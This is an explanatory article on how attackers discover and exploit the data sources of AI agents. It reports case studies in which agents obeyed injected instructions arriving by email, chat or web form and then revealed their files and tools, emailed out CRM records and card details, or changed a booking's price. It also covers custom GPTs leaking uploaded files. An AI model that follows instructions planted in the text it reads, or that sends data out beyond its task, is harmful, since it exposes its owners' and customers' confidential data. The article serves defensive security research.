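# How adversaries discover the data sources an AI agent can access, and what they learn from them

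## What an AI agent can read and where that is recorded

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and act on the results, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, search internal documents, write software and handle incoming mail. Much of this work requires information the model did not learn in training, such as a current price, a customer's order history or the wording of an internal policy. Developers therefore connect the agent to data sources, which are files, databases, search indexes, mailboxes and other services it can read. The agent's configuration, meaning the settings that define it, records those connections.

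That record interests attackers because they can learn from it which sources an agent can read, and so something about what data its owner keeps, where, and whether the agent is worth attacking. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the discovery of these sources under the name "Embedded Knowledge" in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

### How an agent gets knowledge from outside its training

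A language model by itself can only produce text. Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that a developer extends the model with tools, and that the prompt (the text the model receives) has to describe when each tool applies and how to call it. To use a tool, the model writes a call with suitable parameters. Ordinary software around the model runs the call and puts the result into a further prompt, from which the model composes its reply. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this software the "harness" and treat an agentic model as the language model plus its harness. Credentials and service addresses normally stay in the harness, but the tool descriptions have to go into the prompt, and a model can repeat its prompt to whoever is talking to it.

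Uploaded files are the simplest kind of source. A builder attaches a handbook or a price list, and the platform either places the text in the prompt or makes it searchable. For larger collections, builders usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from a document store and gives them to the model before it answers. In the common form that Weber describes, software extracts the documents' text, splits it into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts the user's question the same way, then selects the chunks with the most similar vectors, without the model's involvement, and inserts them into the prompt.

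In agentic RAG, the model decides what to look up and calls a search or query tool to do so. A database tool can return rows from live records, and an enterprise search tool can reach intranets, wikis and document collections that no one person in the company has read in full. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, gives services a uniform way to describe the functions they offer. An agent may also draw on notes about the user. A model retains nothing between calls, so to "remember" a user, the harness has to save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. Those notes may contain information that nobody considered part of a knowledge base.

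### One question, from the user to the answer

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent. Its knowledge base combines help articles, learning content and small websites of product documentation. A processing pipeline splits the material into chunks, prepares it for search and tags each document with its product line, locale (language or region) and snapshot date.

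Suppose a LinkedIn member asks how to change the card that pays for a subscription. The harness assembles a prompt from the question, the recent conversation and a system prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions on the agent's task, tone and use of tools. The model can then call a retrieval tool, but it doesn't have to, and some requests should go to a human consultant. For this question a search makes sense, so the model writes a query. The search engine finds passages that match by wording and by meaning, and a second step ranks the results by relevance. Each passage comes back with its provenance, which is its web address, locale and source. The model then writes an answer from the passages and can cite them.

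LinkedIn attaches those details for citation and audit, according to Wang and colleagues, and grounding an agent in identifiable documents also seems to improve its answers. In an offline test on 100 past support conversations, the full agent made unsupported claims in fewer than 0.1% of responses, compared with 4.8% to 6.2% for three simpler retrieval set-ups. In a two-week trial on live traffic, the share of product and technical questions that the system resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%. The trial changed the prompts, the retrieval and the evaluation together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from retrieval. Still, a company that sees results like these is unlikely to remove the source details.

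In this case the details reveal little, since LinkedIn writes help articles for its customers to read. If the same design indexed contracts or medical records, it would attach an equally exact address to every confidential passage. When LinkedIn refreshes its content, the pipeline directs searches to the latest snapshot but leaves the superseded documents in the store. Many other agents can also read memory from earlier sessions, but this one carries over only what a continuing conversation needs.

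### The places that record an agent's connections

MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* sorts the files that define an agent into four groups: system prompts, tool configuration, skills and workflows, and the environment and deployment settings that govern how the agent runs. Traces of the connections also turn up outside those files. Taken together, an adversary might find them in:

- the settings page, or dashboard, where the builder attaches files and switches tools on;
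- configuration files, which tell the harness which tools and external sources to load and often contain credentials, such as keys and tokens, as well;
- the agent's instructions, if they tell the model which source to consult for which kind of question;
- the tool descriptions, which may name a service such as SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's document stores;
- citations, which give an ordinary user the title or address of a document along with the answer;
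- logs of the agent's activity, since a log that lets an engineer check an answer against its sources has to identify those sources;
- public documentation, including engineering blogs and research papers.

LinkedIn's public paper is an example of the last item. It lists the support agent's three sources and describes how the company tags them.

Some of these places are much harder to reach than others. An outsider needs a stolen account, access to the machine or an owner's mistake to open a settings page or configuration file. Instructions and tool descriptions are in the prompt, so an outsider who can only chat with the agent may be able to get it to reveal them. MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* lists asking the agent directly, along with reading dashboards and files, as a way to learn its set-up. An outsider can read the agent's citations without any trick.

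### Why an agent may need a catalogue of its own sources

An agent with a dozen folders and databases needs a rough description of what is in each before it can pick one, so it is hard to withhold that information from the agent as a precaution. The choice is fairly simple for LinkedIn's model, which has a single consolidated knowledge base to search.

*Knowledge-as-Skill* (Wu, 2026) explains that when designers let the model decide what to look up, the agent does not know what the knowledge base contains. A conventional search tool returns fragments with little sign of which document they came from or whether a better one exists elsewhere. When a search returns nothing useful, the agent cannot easily tell whether the document is missing or the query was badly worded.

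Wu's remedy is a catalogue in three layers. At the top, a short discovery file gives the name, scope and purpose of the knowledge base, and the harness can keep its description in the system prompt at all times. Below that, every directory has an index with a link and one sentence for each entry. Each document begins with a block of metadata, which must include a type, title and description. Optional fields cover tags, the original file, who verified the text and when it will go out of date. The agent works down through the layers and opens a full document only if the metadata suggest it is relevant.

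The evidence that this works is thin so far. Wu tested the design on 200 expert-written questions about 6,221 help articles from the website builder Wix. The agent could list directories, read files and submit an answer, with up to 15 turns per question. A judging model scored its answers 0.889 for factual accuracy, compared with a reported 0.767 for a similar system, Corpus2Skill. Wu's agent also took more turns on average (4.0 against 2.4) and read more irrelevant material. The two systems used different models and prompts, and Wu treats the comparison as directional only. Corpus2Skill also gives the agent a catalogue, and Wu did not test either system against ordinary RAG with the same agent, so the results don't show how much a catalogue adds. The case for a catalogue rests mainly on reasoning about what an agent has to know, not on measurement, though that reasoning seems sound to me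 as a matter of design.

The same catalogue would also be useful to an intruder, and an agent that can consult such a catalogue can usually repeat its contents. One of Wu's sample descriptions lists product decisions, engineering standards, incident response and metric definitions, and a sample metadata block names the original Word file and the team that checked it.

### The ATLAS entry

MITRE's *Embedded Knowledge* defines a technique in which adversaries "may attempt to discover the data sources a particular agent can access." These sources may contain intellectual property, customer data, internal policies or credentials. According to MITRE, identifying them gives the adversary a better idea of the agent's role, and may also expose confidential information or reveal valuable targets for a further attack.

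The entry, numbered AML.T0084.000, is one of four under the parent technique "Discover AI Agent Configuration". Its neighbours concern other parts of the same configuration:

- Tool Definitions covers the tools an agent can use, and so the actions open to anyone who takes control of it.
- Activation Triggers covers the events that set an agent to work, such as an incoming email or a new document.
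- Call Chains covers paths in an agent's code that run from a user's input or the model's output to a function that executes commands.

The categories overlap. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* notes that a list of tools may reveal external data sources, so reading the list can count under two of them.

MITRE added Embedded Knowledge to the catalogue on 30 September 2025 and Call Chains on 30 March 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) credits the new agent techniques of September 2025 to a collaboration with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques from the joint work, adapted from its own open-source list, the AI Agents Attack Matrix.

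The September 2025 release also introduced a maturity rating for every technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise, which is an authorised mock attack, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system. "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), Embedded Knowledge and its three neighbours are all rated "Demonstrated". Security researchers' work on a customer service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, described in the next section, is one such demonstration. The rating does not rule out criminal use, because MITRE can only take account of incidents that come to light, and an attacker who asks a chatbot a few questions leaves little for a victim to notice or report.

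As of early December 2026, the newest ATLAS release appears to be version 2026.07, with entries dated as late as 31 July. This is a little odd, because *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced in May that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-focused techniques on 13 October, but these belong to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general.

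### Finding a source, reading it and carrying it off

ATLAS separates discovery from two later stages, collection and exfiltration. Discovery is learning which sources, tools and triggers an agent has. Collection is obtaining what the sources contain, and MITRE's *Data from AI Services* describes how an adversary can use an agent to collect data that an ordinary user could not open directly. Exfiltration is moving the data to a place the adversary controls, for instance by having the agent send an email.

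An attack doesn't have to go through all three stages in order. For example, a malicious email tool that secretly copies every message to its author steals data even if no one has first listed the agent's sources. ATLAS rates exfiltration through agent tools as "Realized", one step above Embedded Knowledge, but because exfiltration can happen without discovery, the higher rating doesn't prove that discovery has also occurred in real incidents. Stages can also happen together, as when a cited answer gives a document's name and part of its text in the same reply.

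An adversary may learn that a source exists, what it is called, how its owner has structured it, or what it contains. ATLAS does not grade these degrees of discovery. The table compares LinkedIn's support agent with a hypothetical agent for a personnel department.

| What the adversary learns | LinkedIn's support agent | Imaginary personnel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | It searches a knowledge base | It can look up staff records |
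| Name | Help articles, learning content, product documentation sites | A database called "Redundancies 2027" |
| Structure | Tags for product, locale and snapshot date | Columns for employee, salary and leaving date |
| Contents | The text of a help article | One employee's leaving date |

The first three rows are discovery and the fourth is collection, but harm can begin during discovery. The name of the imaginary database reveals a plan before anyone has read a record. Knowing a database's structure also helps an adversary collect data, because they can request exactly the columns they need.

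The reliability of this information also depends on how the adversary got it. A configuration file shows the connections the harness loads. An agent's own description of its sources is model output, and models sometimes make things up, so the adversary can't be sure that a file named in a chat exists without checking.

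## A customer service agent that named its own files

In February 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity, which later worked with MITRE on the agent techniques in ATLAS, told Microsoft that they could email a customer service agent and get the names of its files and tools in reply. They had used those names to obtain a complete file and dozens of customer records. No employee had to click on or approve anything.

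ATLAS records the attack as case study AML.CS0037. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, a copy of the entry, labels it an exercise, meaning researchers staged it. Zenity wrote up the discovery separately from the theft, so a reader can see how each piece of information helped the attacker.

### A replica of an agent that McKinsey had shown

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building agents without programming. A builder writes instructions in plain English, attaches files and switches on tools. In late October 2024 Microsoft released a video of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with it. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a two-part account of the research, McKinsey's agent watched an inbox where clients sent requests for work. For each new message, without human involvement, it looked up the client's earlier engagements, chose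 a suitable consultant and emailed that consultant the relevant background.

Zenity did not attack McKinsey's agent. Its researchers built a simpler one with the same mechanics and attacked that. Besides a detailed set of instructions, the replica had:

- a trigger that set it to work whenever an email reached the customer service inbox, whoever had sent it;
- one file, "Customer Support Account Owners.csv", which listed the support representative responsible for each customer account;
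- a tool for looking up records in Salesforce, a widely used system for customer relationship management (CRM), where companies keep details of their customers and their dealings with them;
- a tool for sending email.

In normal use, the agent would read a customer's request, find the right representative in the file, fetch the customer's history from Salesforce and forward everything to that representative. Mitchell (2025) reported in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that the Salesforce account was a sandbox, or test environment, so the attack put no real customers' details at risk.

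The demonstration shows what this design allowed on Microsoft's platform in early 2025, but it isn't evidence that an outsider could have reached McKinsey's client data. McKinsey's agent drew on several databases, while the replica had only Salesforce, and a promotional video is unlikely to show every restriction on an agent. Zenity's articles don't always distinguish the replica from the original. For instance, they refer to "the same McKinsey agent" that Microsoft had featured.

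### Signs of an agent behind the inbox

MITRE divides the attack into fourteen steps. In the first, the researchers search an organisation's website for support addresses that an agent might manage, then send ordinary emails and check the automatic replies for signs of AI. Zenity's own account starts later, with an attacker who already has the address. The researchers had built the target themselves, so MITRE's first step is best read as describing what an outsider would have to do.

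At this point the attacker only suspects that an AI agent is reading the inbox. To test this, the researchers wrote an email containing a prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that a model treats as instructions. It was meant to make any agent reading the inbox send a message to an address the researchers had chosen. An ordinary auto-responder would not follow the request, and an employee would probably ignore it or ask what it meant. A message arriving at the chosen address would therefore be good evidence that a language model had read the email and acted on it.

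The researchers could infer from the reply that an agent was present and would follow instructions from a stranger. Incoming email was evidently its trigger, because nothing else had happened to set it off. The agent also must have had a tool for sending email, because it had replied. MITRE files these last two inferences under ATLAS's categories for triggers and tools, although the agent had not yet described its own set-up.

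Because the researchers had inferred what triggered the agent, they could return as often as they liked by writing again, without an account or password. They had also inferred that it had an email tool, so they could receive its answers and had a way to get data out before they knew what data there was.

The replica's ordinary job was to write to colleagues inside the company, but its email tool also accepted outside addresses. Microsoft (2026) later made the general point that an injection can distort the output of a tool that only summarises text, but can cause an agent to take an action. In this case, the attacker could discover the agent's files because the agent could send email outside the company. If it had read the same inbox but could only file notes internally, it might still have followed the email's instructions, but the attacker would have learned nothing.

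### The file name and the Salesforce tool

The researchers next changed the email to ask for the names of the agent's knowledge sources, Copilot Studio's term for attached files and similar material. The agent sent back "Customer Support Account Owners.csv". MITRE records this step as Embedded Knowledge.

An outsider can learn from those four words that the company assigns particular people to its customer accounts and keeps the assignments in one list, which the agent can read. The file extension indicates a plain-text table, so the contents are probably in rows and columns. The name doesn't show how long the table is or whether it includes anything confidential. It was useful mainly because the researchers could now ask for that particular file by name.

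The researchers sent another altered email, this time asking about the agent's tools. The agent named its email tool, which confirmed the earlier inference, and its tool for retrieving Salesforce records. It also listed tools the researchers had never added, including the internal one that Copilot Studio agents use to search their knowledge sources. An attacker learns little about this company from the search tool's name, but the name may help them with other Copilot Studio agents, which use the same tool.

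The Salesforce tool was the more valuable discovery. The only file attached to the agent was a short staff list, and the customer records weren't listed among its knowledge sources because the agent accessed them through the tool. An attacker or security team that looked only at attached files would have missed the agent's largest source of data.

Zenity's researchers could check the agent's answers against their own settings. A real attacker could not have ruled out an invented file name until the next stage, when they could request the file and see whether the agent returned it.

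### From names to contents

Once the researchers knew the file name and the agent's lookup and email tools, they could write requests tailored to the agent. They next used an injection to try to make the agent copy the file into an email. Zenity Labs reports that the complete contents arrived within seconds. The file had only about ten rows because this was a scaled-down test, but Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows in a single attempt.

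Another email told the agent to fetch customer records with the Salesforce tool and send those too. The reply contained dozens of full records, as many as would fit in one message. MITRE describes the agent retrieving every record in the CRM, and Zenity also writes of the "entire" CRM. However, Zenity does not give the number of records in the sandbox, so "dozens" is the firmest figure available. An attacker could presumably have obtained more records by sending more emails, but Zenity does not report testing how many.

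Each request collected and exfiltrated data in a single step, so the data never sat in an unusual place where a security team might have noticed it.

It is less clear how much learning the file name beforehand helped. Zenity says the name let the attacker get the file, and a request that names its target does seem less likely to fail than a vague one. But Zenity doesn't describe testing a request for the contents without the name. The replica had only one file, so a request for all its data might have worked too. The name would matter more for an agent with hundreds of documents, where a vague request would return scattered passages and an attacker would have to choose which document to ask for.

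### Microsoft's fix and Zenity's objection

Zenity reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center on 21 February 2025. Microsoft opened a case on 28 February and confirmed the behaviour on 13 March. It issued a fix on 24 April, and Zenity tested it the next day and found that the attack no longer worked. On 28 April Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with information disclosure as its impact, and paid Zenity $8,000.

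Zenity published its findings only afterwards. In June, *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) described the discovery stage, and the account of the data theft followed in July. The researchers presented the work in August at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. By then, the emails in the articles no longer worked against Copilot Studio.

Microsoft did not explain how the fix worked. Zenity Labs concluded from testing that it was mainly "prompt shielding", which examines incoming text and stops suspected injections before they reach the agent. Zenity doubts that such filters can solve the problem, because an attacker can disguise the same request with a harmless topic, a different tone or another language, and there are too many possible versions to block. Zenity compares this to fighting malware, where adding one more sample to a list of banned files does not end the threat.

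Zenity is a little unfair to Microsoft in treating classifiers and blocklists as much the same thing. A classifier learns from examples, so unlike a list of known wordings, it can catch some wordings it has never seen. A good classifier would make an attacker try more often, but an attacker who can write to a public inbox can try many times with almost no effort and only needs to succeed once. Zenity therefore seems right that filters can't guarantee protection, even if it understates how much they might help.

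Zenity also asserted that injections remained possible after the fix, but did not publish one that worked. Others soon supplied evidence from a sister product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a user's own mail and documents. In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison described an attack on it that the security group Aim Labs had reported. The attack's first step was to get past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. Microsoft fixed that too. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, described three more ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through emails, with no click from the user.

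As a security vendor, Zenity benefits if customers conclude that a platform's own protection isn't enough. Its co-founder Michael Bargury said that this sort of hijacking "is not a vulnerability you can fix" and that companies will have to manage it. Mitchell also reports Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were open to similar injections. Mitchell doesn't explain how Zenity got this number or whether anyone had tested those agents, which could be publicly reachable without being vulnerable.

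Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, a commentary for administrators of Microsoft's office software, begins with similar wariness. Its author instinctively distrusts reports from security researchers, having seen many that exaggerate to promote a company, but takes this one seriously because Microsoft did. That is sensible, since Microsoft had no obvious reason to confirm an embarrassing flaw and pay for it unless the attack worked. However, Microsoft confirmed only the attack on the replica, not Zenity's wider claims about other agents.

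The commentary also covers a problem that Zenity's articles omit. Microsoft keeps records of what users ask Copilot and what it answers, but an administrator looking for an attack would need to know what to search for. One record of customer data going to an outside address could be easy to miss among thousands of legitimate messages. The author thought stopping staff from building agents would be an overreaction, and preferred to limit the work to a small group whose agents are reviewed before release.

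Zenity's most direct advice was to specify which addresses can trigger an agent, though a customer service inbox that refuses strangers has limited use.

### Tenable's travel agent

After the April 2025 fix, an agent on the same platform still described its tools to someone in a chat. Tenable, another security company, used Copilot Studio to build a travel agent that let customers book a trip, receive a summary and change a reservation. It published the results on 11 December as *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025). The agent kept reservations in SharePoint and had a separate knowledge base of extras, such as spa days, with their prices. The researchers filled the SharePoint file with invented names and card numbers, and gave the agent instructions restricting its behaviour.

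When the researchers asked the agent directly which tools it had, it refused to answer. But they were free to try again, and when they reworded the request using a variant of a known prompt injection, the agent listed every action it could perform, with a name and description for each.

The list showed that the agent could read, create and update SharePoint items, but not how far those abilities went. Tenable had chosen a tool that fetches one item rather than several, believing this would limit customers to one reservation at a time. The researchers then asked for three consecutive reservation numbers in one ordinary message, with no prompt injection. The agent ran the tool three times and returned the card details for all three reservations.

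This case shows that a tool list may not reliably show what an agent can reach. The tool's name suggested a narrow permission, and the builders themselves had misread it. An attacker who trusted the name would also have underestimated the agent's access. The researchers learned the real limits by experimenting, and the reservation numbers were easy to guess because they were sequential.

Tenable had intended the update tool for changes such as new dates or extra guests, but its permission also covered the price field. The researchers got the agent to change a trip's price from $1,000 to $0. Attackers may therefore want to discover an agent's tools even if they have no interest in its data.

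Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the weakness to how the agent interprets language, not to the platform's code. That seems only partly right, because nothing in Tenable's set-up checked whether the person asking about a reservation had made it, and the builders had left the price editable. A conventional booking website with the same gaps would have leaked card details too. The language model made the gaps easy to find and use because the researchers only had to ask in ordinary sentences.

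Tenable, like Zenity, sells AI security products, and it designed the agent it attacked. Its test shows that a builder can make these mistakes while trying to be careful, but it doesn't show how many builders do. It also doesn't prove that the April fix had failed, because Zenity's injections arrived by email through a trigger, while Tenable's researchers typed theirs into a chat, and Microsoft may not have applied the same filter to both.

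### Forms as another way in

Even if a company blocks strangers from emailing its agent, they can still send it text through a web form. In April 2026 Capsule Security, a new security company, published web form attacks on Copilot Studio and Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents.

Capsule named the Microsoft flaw ShareLeak. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) explains that the attacker puts an injection in an ordinary SharePoint form field, such as the comments field. An agent that processes the submissions receives the comment together with its own instructions, with no reliable boundary between them, and treats the attacker's text as part of those instructions. In Capsule's test, the agent then looked up customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers in connected SharePoint lists and emailed them out.

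According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), one of Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still left. Software meant to stop confidential data leaving the company did not react either, because the agent sent the data through Outlook, Microsoft's email service, using an action it was allowed to take. Zenity had objected that filters will miss new wordings. In Capsule's test, a filter detected the attack and the platform still let it through, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

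Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026, and customers did not need to do anything. The flaw's entry in CVE, the standard public list of software flaws, is CVE-2026-21520, dated 22 January in stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 on the usual severity scale, and an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by a user. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that Microsoft rated it critical and listed it as not exploited.

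CSO Online and VentureBeat describe the flagged request as part of Capsule's original testing, and neither mentions a successful attack after Microsoft's patch. Claw Times, a news site, went beyond this evidence when it reported that the patch had not fully prevented data from leaving.

In PipeLeak, the Salesforce attack, the attacker submitted an injection through a company's website form for potential customers (leads). The injection stayed in the CRM until an employee asked an Agentforce agent to look at that lead. The agent then retrieved other leads in bulk and emailed them to the attacker. The employee saw no sign that any data had left. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the testing never reached a limit on how much the agent would send. Zenity's replica leaked dozens of records per email, so the amount an agent can leak evidently depends a good deal on how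 the platform and its tools handle large results.

Salesforce acknowledged the injection but described the data theft as "configuration-specific", since customers could have required a person to approve the agent's actions. Paz objected that an agent whose every operation needs approval isn't really an agent. That is a fair objection to approving everything, but a company could require approval only when an agent writes to someone outside. According to Claw Times, Salesforce later said it had fixed the scenario and turned on human confirmation by default for agents' email actions, which seems close to that approach. Capsule, too, had something to sell, and announced its launch and $7 million of investment on the day it published.

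PipeLeak was one of three attacks on Agentforce in about a year that started with a public lead form. The first was ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) describes how the injection sat in the form's description field until an employee used an agent to process the lead. Salesforce responded by restricting the web addresses an agent could send data to. PipeLeak avoided this restriction by using email.

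Zenity published the third attack, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that it also got around the restriction on web addresses, this time by hiding the data in the lookups computers make to find a website. Zenity had told Salesforce about the attack in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August. Each fix addressed one way of getting data out, but the agents kept reading strangers' text alongside customer records.

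Builders also have to consider ways data can leave other than by email to an outsider. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses a Microsoft agent that, without approval, could send email only to its own user. Those messages could contain images that made the user's computer contact an outside website when the user opened them, so an attacker could still obtain data.

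The published accounts of ShareLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed describe no separate discovery stage like the one in Zenity's first attack. This may be partly because the researchers already knew their test systems, but an attacker may also need less discovery on a standard product. Anyone familiar with Salesforce can expect a company's CRM to contain accounts, contacts and deals. The SalesBleed injection requested company names and deal sizes, and Zenity notes that it could have requested anything else the agent's query tool could reach. By contrast, one organisation made up the name "Customer Support Account Owners.csv" for its own file, and an outsider would have had little chance of guessing it.

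## The uploaded files of custom GPTs

Visitors to custom GPTs, the chatbots that people build on OpenAI's ChatGPT, could learn the names of uploaded files without asking, because the service sent the names to their browsers. Zenity's researchers, by contrast, had to send a carefully worded email to learn the name of one file. Two academic teams have measured how often the service exposed file names this way, and how often it exposed the files' contents too.

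### What a builder uploads and what a visitor sees

A builder makes a custom GPT by writing instructions in plain English and switching on capabilities such as web search. The builder can also upload up to 20 files, each as large as 512 MB, for the GPT to consult. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* recommends uploading reference material, such as documentation, guides, handbooks or "internal content". By January 2024, two months after the launch, people had created about three million custom GPTs.

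The public page shows the GPT's name, a description and some example questions. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, people may be able to see this page without signing in, though they need an account to chat. The page isn't meant to show visitors the uploaded files, but a website usually sends a browser more data than it displays, and anyone with a little technical knowledge can read the rest. If that data includes a file's name, a visitor can find the name even though it isn't on the page.

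Builders cannot read other people's conversations with their GPTs. This protects users' privacy, but it also makes builders unlikely to notice when someone is trying to get the files.

### Early warnings in 2023

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023, and the first reports of leaking files appeared within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) reports that by 14 November OpenAI was warning builders on the upload screen that conversations might include file contents, and that people could download the files if Code Interpreter was on. Code Interpreter lets ChatGPT write and run programs. OpenAI had not answered the outlet's questions, so it was unclear whether the company considered this a bug or a feature.

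Later that month, a builder called alex-feel came across GPTs Hunter, an outside directory that listed the number, names and sizes of the files in other people's GPTs. In *Concerns About File Information Extraction from GPTs Uploads*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, alex-feel reported that the directory was also right about their own GPT. The code of every GPT's public page contained the list of files and the tools its builder had switched on, and visitors could get it without logging in. alex-feel had first suspected a security flaw in one of OpenAI's APIs. The owner of GPTs Hunter replied in the thread that the site only displayed what OpenAI was already sending out and could not download the files.

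Anyone could browse the directory and compare the data sources of many GPTs with little effort and without contacting any of them, so the builders had nothing to detect.

Researchers soon tried to get the files themselves. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used prompt injections to retrieve uploaded files from most of the GPTs it tested. It pointed out that someone with both the files and the instructions could copy a GPT and pass it off as their own. In 2024, Su and colleagues reported a success rate of 41.2% on 1,000 GPTs. Zhang and colleagues had little success downloading the original files.

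These early results are hard to interpret. Researchers commonly counted a leak when a GPT produced a file name or some contents. But the GPT could have made up either, and nobody had an independent list of the files to check against.

### Five routes by which file details leaked

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, avoided this problem by examining the data the service sent as well as the GPTs' answers. They began with the listings of 651,022 GPTs in OpenAI's GPT Store, collected in July 2024. Of these GPTs, 154,870 (24%) had uploaded files, an average of four each.

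Chatting with every GPT would have taken years under OpenAI's usage limits, so the researchers approached the 1,000 most used and 500 chosen at random. They reached 1,466 and recorded the messages that passed between the service and the browser. For downloads, they tested 450 randomly chosen GPTs that had files. They found five routes:

| Route | What a visitor could obtain | How often |
|---|---|---|
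| Store listing | Number and types of files, with an ID for each | 154,870 GPTs |
| Start of a conversation | Titles, types, sizes and IDs | No separate rate, but the message that carried them opened every conversation |
| File search | Titles and full text | 55.3% of files in the tested GPTs |
| Code Interpreter | The original files | 95.95% of GPTs with the tool on, none with it off |
| Asking the GPT | Titles, and sometimes contents | Titles 84.2% accurate with Code Interpreter on, 65.4% with it off |

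The first two routes both arose because the service sent the browser a complete record and relied on the browser to display only the suitable parts, when it should have removed the rest before sending. The store page did not need any file details. OpenAI seems to have improved the public data since 2023, because file names and sizes no longer appeared in the listings. But a signed-in visitor still received both in a message that was sent at the start of a conversation but not displayed.

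File search had a more serious fault. The user of a RAG system only needs the answer, but OpenAI's service also sent the retrieved material to the browser, often including the whole file. It appeared to work through a GPT's files from smallest to largest and stop at a total of about 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 English words). If so, small files were more likely to leak than large ones, which would explain why 89% of the .docx Word documents leaked but only 51% of the PDFs.

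None of this required a prompt injection. The researchers compared two quite different opening messages and saw no difference in the file data returned. Even if a builder told the GPT to refuse questions about its files, and it refused every one, the service could still send the files.

Code Interpreter runs its programs in a sandbox, an isolated workspace that also holds the builder's files. By the time of the study, OpenAI allowed only the builder to download these files, so it evidently no longer considered downloads by others something builders had to accept. However, this restriction covered only the stored files, and a visitor could still get the information in them out of the sandbox in another form. Shen and colleagues obtained files from 284 of the 296 GPTs that had Code Interpreter on. Six of the 12 failures were due to a technical error. The other six occurred because the builder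 had instructed the GPT not to reveal its files, but the contents were still available through file search.

From these results, the researchers estimate that files could be downloaded from about 80,000 GPTs in the store, which had nearly 390,000 files in total. They also think the builder-only check explains why Zhang and colleagues had so little success.

The results of simply asking GPTs about their files are useful beyond custom GPTs, because they measure how far an attacker can trust an agent's description of its own sources. Some GPTs named only part of their files, and others invented files that didn't exist. The answers were better with Code Interpreter on, probably because the model could look at the files. An attacker with only the chat gets a mostly correct list, but any single entry may be wrong.

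### A second measurement

Yan, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem*, reached a similar result with a different sample. They took 8,000 popular GPTs in eight categories and found 1,331 with uploaded files, of which 1,142 responded to their tests. The network traffic contained the full text of 3,645 files from 618 GPTs. Those 618 were 46% of the GPTs with files, or 54% of those that responded.

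When the researchers asked for the files in the chat, up to 885 GPTs appeared to reveal them. This figure is less reliable because the software looked for refusals and denials in the replies and did not check the file names against a true list. Some of the 885 may have named files that didn't exist. When the team checked 20 GPTs by hand, they also found that some named more files in the chat than the traffic contained, such as ten files instead of five. The 100,000-token limit that Shen and colleagues observed could explain the difference.

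In seven of the categories, more than half of the GPTs with files revealed them in response to the more effective kind of request. The share was 82% in programming but under 5% in writing, and the reason for this difference is unclear. Yan and colleagues suggest that technical and knowledge-heavy GPTs are especially vulnerable, but this hardly explains so large a gap. The builders' instructions probably don't explain it either, because writing GPTs leaked just as rarely through network traffic, where instructions should make little difference.

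Leaks on this scale seem avoidable, even when a chatbot can use files. Shen and colleagues repeated their tests on two other platforms, using their own bots and test files. Poe, a service owned by Quora, openly showed file titles and contents in a window of sources. On FlowGPT, which also hosts user-built bots, they found no leak in the data, and the bot refused every request. The tests were too small to show that FlowGPT is secure, but they suggest that OpenAI had other options.

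### What a title and a size reveal

Someone can often infer a good deal about a file from its title and size alone. In one record that the study reproduces, a GPT had a file called "Learning_React_(2020).pdf" with 110,102 tokens. React is a widely used tool for building websites, and 110,000 tokens is roughly 80,000 words, about the length of a book. A visitor could reasonably conclude that the GPT teaches web programming from a complete manual, and that the manual may belong to a publisher. The same GPT had a "Guidebook.pdf" of 958 tokens, which is at most a couple of pages despite the title.

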